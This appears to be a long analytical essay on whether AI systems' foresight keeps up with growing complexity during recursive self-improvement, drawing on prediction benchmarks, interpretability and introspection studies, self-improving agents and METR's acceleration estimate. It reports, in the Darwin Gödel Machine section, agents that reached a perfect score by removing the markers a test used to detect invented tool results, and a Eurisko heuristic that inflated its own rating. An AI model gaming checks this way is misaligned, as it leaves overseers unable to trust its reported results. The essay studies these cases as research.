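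The tasks are also easier than real frontier research because each has a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified, and none of the human solutions, contained a component new to the literature, so the benchmark measures skill at tuning, combining and adapting known methods.

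A designer could achieve a high multiplier through foresight or by running informative tests and learning quickly from them, so Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately. They took 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts at four of the tasks and asked models from several generations to predict each experiment's score from its description and the results of the experiments before it.

They measured the error relative to the typical change from one score to the next. Predicting that each score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.61. Because of randomness in training, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. Since GPT-4 Turbo, the models' error has fallen by about 0.05 a year, and they have now closed half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

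This progress is steady but much slower than doubling every three months. Recent models' taste may come more from designing informative experiments and interpreting them than from predicting scores. Small gains in prediction may also add up over the 20 or more experiments in each attempt. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, so the rapid growth of the multiplier is not evidence that foresight is growing at the same rate.

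### Whether accuracy holds as the system grows

Those 1,173 experiments stay the same while the predictors improve, so the test shows how foresight rises with a designer's skill. It doesn't show how foresight falls as the system being changed becomes more complex, which also determines whether foresight keeps up with complexity. This limit matters for Jaffe and Sherburn's forecast. Putting the recent trend in taste into their forecasting model raises the chance that better taste alone would make progress keep accelerating from 51% to 88%, but only if taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on one chip.

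The systems in all these studies are small by the standards of frontier AI:

| Study | Systems whose results the AI had to predict or improve |
|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Models for small contests, with runs of at most 15 minutes |
| *Language Models as AI Research World Models* | Language models of 100 million to 7 billion parameters |
| Zhao and colleagues | Standard networks of up to 412 million parameters in pretraining, and models of up to about 35 billion in fine-tuning |
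| Jaffe and Sherburn | Models that fit on one H100 chip; a published sample task trains one of 33.5 million parameters |

The companies behind the strongest predictors don't publish the models' sizes. But even Qwen3-Next-80B, a mid-sized open model that Zhao and colleagues tested, has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest standard network in their pretraining runs. (Those runs also include networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, which may be much larger.) So most of the evidence is about large systems predicting the behavior of much smaller ones, while a self-improving AI has to predict the effects of changes to a system about as large as itself or larger.

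Size alone may not stop a small model from predicting how larger ones train. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters to forecast runs, and it predicted loss curves as well as Claude Opus 5 did, including those from fine-tuning runs with models of up to about 35 billion parameters. But it had seen the first fifth of each curve, and smooth curves are easy to extend whatever the size of the model that produced them.

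*Language Models as AI Research World Models* comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it includes the same type of language model at 100 million and 190 million parameters. Without records, Claude Opus 5's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the results for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one. With records from other settings, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.78. Each figure is based on 71 changes, so chance could easily move it by 0.1, which is enough to hide a moderate decline. The larger model also has the same design as the smaller one, so it may have no more features that must fit together.

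A better experiment would combine two comparisons suggested earlier, between older and newer AIs and between simple and complex systems. Researchers would run the same kinds of changes on every system, repeat some of them to measure the noise, and give each AI the same number of past records. The results might look like these invented correlations:

| | Simpler system | More complex system |
|---|---|---|
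| Older AI | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Newer AI | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In this example, the newer AI is better at predicting both systems. But if the older AI designs the simpler system and the newer AI designs the more complex one, the correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.6 between generations, so foresight is growing more slowly than complexity. A benchmark with a fixed set of experiments would show only the rise from 0.7 to 0.8 on the simpler system.

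Distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.6 with reasonable confidence requires testing about 270 changes per system. At $3 per H100-hour and without repeat runs, that would cost about $15,000 for the 100-million-parameter model above and about $330,000 for reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter one. An AI company could easily afford both, but not 270 full training runs of a frontier model. For the largest systems, researchers would have to test changes to cheaper stages such as fine-tuning, or extrapolate from the smaller systems.

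## Measuring how well AI models understand themselves and each other

In a 2023 comparison, OpenAI had AI models explain the parts of neural networks, varying both the explaining model and the network it studied. It did not ask the models to predict the results of experiments on those networks. But explanation is one possible source of foresight, since a designer who knows how a network works should be better able to predict what a change will do to it.

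### Explaining neurons automatically

A neuron in a language model is a small unit that computes one number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. In automated interpretability, AI models explain the neurons of another model in three steps:

1. An explainer model sees some text with the neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short explanation, such as "responds to ships and the sea".
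2. A simulator model sees only the explanation and some text, and predicts the activation on each word.
3. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. A common score is the correlation between them.

In this invented example, the first explanation scores 0.97 and the second −0.28:

| | The | ship | left | Boston | harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
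| Predicted from "ships and the sea" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted from "places" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Just over 1,000 explanations (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. More capable explainers scored higher on average, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. The method worked poorly on larger networks, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

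The score rises with a better explainer (b in the break-even rate) and falls with a larger network (a), so insight keeps up with network growth only if explainers improve fast enough.

A high score didn't guarantee a useful explanation, either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* checked whether GPT-2's neurons responded to everything their explanations covered and nothing else, and whether they affected how the model handled the concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. The lack of causal effect is worse for a designer, who needs to know what will happen when a part changes.

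### Similar explainers and larger ones

When one model explains another, its similarity to that model can matter more than its size. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. They tested the models on a kind of pattern that wasn't in the training data. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50, and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.49. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored only 0.13.

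The larger model did worse partly because the two models' activations have different formats. After Li and colleagues trained a translation between them, the larger model's score rose to 0.34, and it did as well as the smaller model on new examples of the kind used in training.

Llama-3-8B explained its successor almost as well as the successor explained itself, which is encouraging for a self-improver whose successor closely resembles it. If a redesign changed the internal format, the designer could lose much of that insight. Every explainer in this comparison was also at least as large as the network it explained, while a self-improver may have to explain a successor larger than itself.

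Newer methods test descriptions more directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes an activation pattern in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone, so anything the description leaves out makes the reconstruction worse.

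### Whether single neurons are understandable

By 2023, many researchers had given up on explaining single neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's activity into a larger number of simpler features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations of a model's computation based on neurons could be as sparse as those based on these features.

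In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that look like random mixtures started with a single theme and expanded from it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

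Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons in the 2023 project at 1.7% by its most generous measure. The model being explained is now about 20 times as large. On these figures, insight has grown much faster than size, but the tools, model design and definition of success also changed. In 2023 an explanation had to predict activations, while the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

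The best evidence that size need not make a model hard to interpret comes from image recognition. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model. Ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly understandable. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. Poor design may therefore explain some of the trouble researchers had interpreting later layers, at least in image models.

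For language models, the evidence across sizes is thinner. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but the detailed companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies one model with 35 billion. AI agents wrote descriptions of its neurons, and a judge model using those descriptions was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text. At that accuracy, most of the passages flagged for a rarely active neuron would be false positives. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, it will flag about 51 of the 1,000 passages, only about one of them correctly.

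Tigges and colleagues also ran a causal test that the 2023 explanations had largely failed. They switched off neurons and replaced their activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neurons contribute, though predicting the effect of a change to the model's training is a different problem.

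Anthropic published supporting results in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Their headline figure doesn't compare models of different sizes. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a designer who knows what each neuron does may still need to predict the combined effect of many edits.

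Critics doubt that researchers understand as much as the 90% figure suggests. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Both percentages could be right, because labeling every neuron doesn't explain how the neurons work together.

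### More neurons to explain

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, provides the clearest measurement across sizes. It covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers kept only the most active neurons on each token and found how many it needed to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, which differ 100-fold in parameters, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number rose much less in some other families. In the Granite models, a fourfold increase in parameters raised it by only 40%.

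A 20-fold increase in the number of neurons doesn't have to make predictions less accurate. If the neurons' effects add up and the errors in their descriptions are independent, the total error grows no faster than the total effect. The descriptions then predict the behavior of 286,000 neurons as well as that of 14,000, although more neurons require more descriptions. If the neurons interact, the problem grows much faster than the number of neurons, because the number of possible pairs rises from about 100 million to 41 billion.

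So it is still unclear whether AI models' ability to explain other models keeps up as those models get larger. To find out, researchers could repeat OpenAI's 2023 comparison with several generations of explainer models and several sizes of one modern model family, and score how well the explanations predict the effects of changes to the models being explained.

### Comparing self-prediction with an outsider's prediction

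Self-knowledge might let an AI explain its behavior more easily than an outsider could. But a model can describe itself accurately without any special access. If it predicts that it would probably solve a problem with a certain function, that prediction may be based only on what programmers usually do. One way to check is to compare the model's predictions of its own behavior with another model's predictions of the same behavior. If the model has useful access to itself, it should predict better than an outsider with the same information.

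In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior, which suggests that the first model had some information that wasn't in the records.

The outsider may also do worse simply because it is a different kind of model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore compared models with nearly identical knowledge. It asked them questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical, then compared their answers with the probabilities they gave to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

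Li and colleagues got a positive result on a task closer to self-improvement, predicting the effect of a change inside a model. They replaced some of Qwen3-8B's internal activity and asked models to predict whether and how its answer would change. After training on such cases, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the change was instead to remove a hint from the question, Qwen3-8B scored 83% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 58%. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored only 5% on the first task and 9% on the second, so any access it had to its own workings was of little use until it learned to report on them.

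Part of a model's advantage in predicting itself could come from being better at predicting both models. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found one such case, in which Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. In another pair, each model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama also described its own features better than Qwen did in the work by Li and colleagues, so differences in predictive ability don't explain all the results.

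Zeng and colleagues also show how poor untrained self-prediction can be. They added a misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem, which changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten trials. When they asked whether the statement would change its answer, GPT-5.5 predicted that it would not. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for one problem would call one of a list of common functions, but the code did so in only one of five attempts.

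The researchers scored such predictions fairly by measuring how much they improved on a simple rule. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time without any self-knowledge. On this measure, 18 models didn't rank in order of general ability, and on some tasks smaller models beat several stronger ones. Training improved self-prediction in versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

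### Planting a state and asking about it

The other kind of experiment changes a model's internal state while leaving its text input alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models this way:

1. Record the model's activity when it is about to discuss a word, such as "dust".
2. Subtract its average activity for other words, which leaves a pattern representing dust.
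3. Add this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detects an injected thought.
4. Count a success only if the model says yes and names the concept, and says yes before it has mentioned the word.

Step 4 prevents the model from reading the answer in its own output. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and neither reported a thought in 100 trials without a planted one. Planting the same patterns didn't make Claude Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions.

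That control matters because smaller models can fail it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that planting concepts in small open models made them more likely to say yes to any question, which fully explained their apparent success at detecting the concepts.

Later experiments suggest that models often detect something unusual without identifying it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed a model toward a concept but nothing was injected into its internal activity. Four open models often classified these trials as injections too, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The paper also cites *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which found that models could detect an injection without reliably identifying its content.

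The internal mechanism fits this account. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in open models to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off other features that normally produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

Even locating a change may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in training, the model was right 11% of the time, the same as chance, while a simple classifier reading its activity was right 98% of the time. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 90% of the time, having learned to report information that was already easy to read from its activity. A classifier did better than chance even on an untrained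 network with random parameters.

An injected pattern four times as strong as normal activity is much easier to find than the reason a model keeps making a certain mistake. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) also found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that models can report only a privileged set of their internal representations, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically. Self-reports may therefore miss most of what a designer would need to know.

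The evidence that more capable models know themselves better is mixed. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, but capability and performance were not strongly related among the others. Post-training also made a large difference. Self-knowledge has improved in some cases, but no experiment has measured whether it grows as fast as the models do.

These tests also require far less than the self-simulation that Zhang and colleagues conjecture is necessary for lasting self-improvement, so passing them wouldn't show that a model had reached that threshold.

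### If explanation falls behind

A self-improving AI that grew faster than its ability to explain itself could still use gradients, tests and records of past experiments, but it would have more trouble foreseeing effects that its tests don't measure. For example, developers use "unlearning" to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and they judge it by whether the model does worse on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the neurons and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A designer who saw only the test scores would think the change had worked, and could be surprised if a later change brought the knowledge back.

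Reading a model's written reasoning can partly make up for missing explanations of how the model works, but that reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely, but over the past year it has moved toward work that can improve safety sooner. Lindsey attributes the shift to urgent safety needs, so it isn't evidence that complete understanding is impossible.

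Prediction can succeed without such explanations because the effects of a change may follow simpler patterns than the network itself. An engineer can predict how the pressure of a gas will change with temperature without tracking individual molecules. Similarly, AI models have predicted the results of training experiments from written descriptions and past results, without an account of what each neuron did.

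Those predictions still required understanding the training method, though not the neurons. Claude Opus 5's prediction about the Muon variant depended mainly on the fact that the model's training already used Muon. Such foresight could keep up with a growing network even if neuron-level explanation fell behind, as long as the training method stayed simple enough to understand and similar changes kept having similar effects. If larger networks began to respond differently to familiar changes, a designer who couldn't explain why would need more experiments to learn the new pattern.

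## Reading the record of systems that improved themselves

Programs that rewrite parts of themselves date back to the 1970s, and AI companies now report that AI is speeding up work on its own successors. Growing foresight could explain these results, but so could more trials or help from the people who ran the systems. Two checks help distinguish between these explanations.

One question is whether the system got better at its tasks or better at improving itself. An agent that rewrites its own code and then solves twice as many programming problems may be no better at choosing its next rewrite. Zhang and colleagues use a scale from Yampolskiy that separates "weak" self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework, from "strong" self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

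The direct test of whether a system has become better at making improvements is to give the old and new versions the same system to improve, with the same number of trials, and compare the results. Where nobody has run that test, the pace of progress is indirect evidence. Scores that rise at a steady pace could come from an improver that never changes, or from one that gets better while its problems get harder. If the pace increases, the improver has become better or has more resources.

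The other thing to check is who supplied the tests, the goals and the computing power. With a reliable test, the system can see which changes worked, so it doesn't have to predict them. With a well-chosen goal, it doesn't have to judge what is worth working on, and more computing power allows for more wrong guesses. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a technical paper's summary of the issue: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment."

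### Eurisko

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematical concepts by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM made good progress at first and then ran out of useful things to do, because its heuristics never changed. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could create new heuristics by applying its existing ones to one another. Its best-known success was designing fleets that won the national tournament of a science-fiction war game in 1981 and 1982.

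Eurisko invented heuristics, so it improved its means of improving. But Lenat reviewed its results between runs, discarded the unpromising ones, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament win. Left alone, the program could make errors it didn't detect. For example, one new heuristic earned a very high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other valuable ideas.

In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave an explanation of the early successes that closely resembles Fisher's. Most of AM's mathematical concepts were only a few lines of code in the programming language Lisp, which is itself close to mathematics, so a small random edit often produced another meaningful concept. The heuristics were much longer, and random edits to them almost always produced nonsense. For Eurisko, Lenat devised a language in which heuristics were also made of short pieces. This made random edits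 productive again for a while, but it gave the program no way to predict which edits would help. Lenat came to think that Eurisko lacked the ordinary knowledge needed to keep learning, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite would help before making it. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes the system, which the company built with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia. What it rewrites is a coding agent, meaning the prompts, tools and procedures around a language model that itself stays fixed. Each round goes as follows:

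1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. A language model reads records of tasks that the parent failed and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

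After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from the original's 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started generating several solutions and choosing among them.

Editing an agent's code is a programming task, so the builders expected better programmers to be better at improving agents. They tested this with a control run in which the original agent made all the changes, and the full system did better. This is evidence that the later agents were better at this task. But the result depends on how well they carried out changes as well as how well they chose them. An agent that makes fewer programming mistakes will turn more suggestions into working code, even if its foresight hasn't improved.

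People supplied nearly everything else, including the benchmarks, the language model, the computing power and the rule for choosing parents, which the agents couldn't change. The builders also asked the system to stop an agent from inventing results for tools it hadn't run. The importance of the tests became clear when some versions got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect invented results.

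The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) offers a more direct test of an improver. Its starting program takes another program and a way of scoring it, and uses a language model to generate better versions. Eric Zelikman and colleagues ran this program on itself, then compared how well the old and new versions improved programs for other tasks. With GPT-4 as the language model, the new version produced better programs. So an AI can make a better improver, at least for one short program, though the researchers had written all the scoring functions.

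### Current scores and future descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine tends to choose high-scoring agents as parents, which makes sense only if such agents tend to have good descendants. Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They found that an agent's benchmark score did not reliably predict its potential for self-improvement. Some lower-scoring agents had better descendants than high-scoring agents whose descendants stopped improving.

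An invented example shows how choosing by score can go wrong:

| | Own score | Scores of its three offspring | Average for the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 40%, 45%, 42% | 44% |
| Agent B | 40% | 48%, 55%, 52% | 49% |

A program that selects agents only by their own scores will keep building on A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade, and builds on the clades that do best, so here it would choose B.

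An agent's score works as a forecast of where a line of changes will lead. If the correlation between score and later success were 0.3, picking the top scorer from a long list would capture about 30% of the best agent's advantage over an average one. A designer can therefore know exactly how good each version is and still be poor at predicting which one to build on. Pooling the results of an agent and its descendants leads to better choices, but it replaces a bad forecast with more trials, because the system has to create and test the descendants first.

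### AIDE² and autoresearch

The company Weco makes AIDE, an agent that does machine-learning research. In July 2026, Weco ran AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites AIDE's code, tests the new version on a varied set of tasks and keeps it only if it beats the previous best. According to Noqta (2026), 100 steps over eight days produced seven successively better versions. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, while the versions it tested used a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, because that allowed far more trials for the same money.

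The count of seven successive improvements is weak evidence that the outer agent could predict what would work, because even a search that learns nothing produces a series of new records. Suppose the quality of each of the 100 rewrites were drawn at random from the same distribution as the original agent's. The first rewrite would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the second a 1 in 3 chance, and the last a 1 in 101 chance. On average, this would produce about 4.2 improvements, and seven or more would occur about 12% of the time. The sizes of the gains, and how they compare with those from random rewrites, would be more informative.

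The run also doesn't show whether the improved AIDE was better at rewriting AIDE. Each new version had to do better research on Weco's tasks, which is a different job. Weco could test this by running the outer loop once with the original AIDE in charge and once with the best new version, using the same language model and tasks for 100 steps each. If the new version found larger gains, its improvement at research would have carried over to rewriting AIDE.

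Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is a simpler loop in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if one measure of error improves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that 20 of about 700 edits survived, or about 3%. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, an average of about 0.6% per surviving edit, and the gains also held on a model twice as deep. The loop works because a failed trial takes only five minutes and the measure of error is reliable. The agent itself stays the same, so the loop doesn't make it better at choosing the next 700 edits.

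### Claude's share of Anthropic's work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counted the merged lines it could attribute to Claude. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

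The share measures who types the code. It is little evidence of who decides what to build, and it doesn't measure speed. Engineers merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, while the other work took as long as before, the engineer would finish the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Human review of all the new code has already become a bottleneck.

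Some of Anthropic's other results come closer to research. In a test repeated with each model, Claude must make the training code for a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Because Claude can time every rewrite, it could have improved either by better predicting which rewrites would help or by trying more of them.

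In another study, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that people had defined. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents spent 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as many as the two people, so part of their lead may come from the number of trials. Their method also failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is more worrying for a self-improver that tests ideas on small models.

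The best evidence about foresight is a test of research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which had seen how the session turned out, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time, or in about 17 more of the moments.

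Those moments favor the AI because Anthropic chose them for the researcher's mistakes. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time on 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well. If both sets are typical, Claude Mythos Preview would make the better choice overall only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were mistakes. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that newer models judge the same situations better, but it doesn't show whether they judge their own, more complex successors as well as older models judged theirs.

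Salvaggio describes a harder test, in which agents had no score to optimize as they worked. They received research questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the researchers who had written the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they did not respond to feedback or change course when an approach was clearly failing.

### METR's estimate

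None of these results measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving overall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this with access to internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed roughly fifteen employees, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

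METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Analysis | Later pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
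| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger. Not everyone on the METR team agreed with the conclusion.

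Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the pace is otherwise unchanged. Including unreleased internal models makes that reading hard to defend. But even a lasting acceleration doesn't have to come from AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in 2024 that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which people developed.

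METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported early signs that it could soon.

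Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said those details could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's claim that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment for it.

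The trend may also look stronger on benchmarks than it really is. Salvaggio points out that much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and that benchmarks tend to contain the same kind of problem. A company could get much faster at raising those scores without speeding up as much at making models that do open-ended research. Still, the estimate is better evidence on recursive self-improvement than a rising score would be, because it concerns the pace of improvement. If it is right, Anthropic's people and AI together have become faster at improving models.

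### Computing power for experiments

AI's share of the credit depends on what the company did with its computing power. METR ruled out the compute that goes into training runs, but researchers also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

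software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies labor by K and the company multiplies research compute by K, progress also rises by a factor of K, with labor accounting for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes. If the pace doubles, those shares correspond to factors of about 1.36, 1.28 and 1.15, which multiply to 2.

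The argument's main weakness is its assumption that extra compute always costs the same. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, notes that AI would get the full 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Anthropic hasn't published figures that would settle how that cost changes. Still, METR's 80% can't be read as the gain from AI's abilities alone, because some of it may depend on buying more experiments for the AI to run.

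### More trials or better foresight

A doubled pace fits several quite different histories. Suppose a designer's directional accuracy is 0.4, so each well-sized step removes 16% of the squared distance to the optimum. Any of these changes would double the pace:

- Accuracy stays at 0.4 and the designer takes twice as many steps.
- The number of steps stays the same and accuracy rises to 0.54.
- Accuracy halves to 0.2 and the designer takes 8.5 times as many steps.

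In the last case, foresight falls behind complexity even as progress speeds up. The company would notice nothing wrong until it could no longer increase its number of trials so quickly.

The gains Anthropic's staff describe sound more like the result of extra trials than of better foresight. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that some ideas once went untested because each could take up to two days to code, and that with AI's help the team now tests many more. Barlark quotes another as saying that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. These accounts fit Lambert's objection that AI speeds up experiments much more than it improves intuition. But Claude has also improved at choosing the next step in a research session, and the TasteVal results show slow gains in predicting experiments. Both effects are probably present, but extra trials seem likely to account for more of the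 speedup so far.

The success rate of experiments can be a misleading way to tell the two apart. Suppose researchers can judge every idea's odds correctly. When an idea takes two days to implement, they try only the ten ideas that each have a 30% chance of working, and get three successes. When AI cuts the work to an hour, they also try 100 ideas that each have a 5% chance, and get five more. The success rate falls from 30% to 7%, although progress has sped up 2.7-fold and foresight hasn't changed. A company should therefore record the odds before each experiment, and check whether ideas with the same predicted odds still succeed as often as they used to.

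Other observations are harder to misread:

| Observation | More trials, unchanged foresight | Better foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute used per unit of progress | Stays the same or rises | Falls |
| Old and new AI improve the same system with equal trials | Equal gains | Larger gains for the new AI |
| Chosen ideas compared with a random sample of rejected ones | Same advantage as before | Larger advantage |
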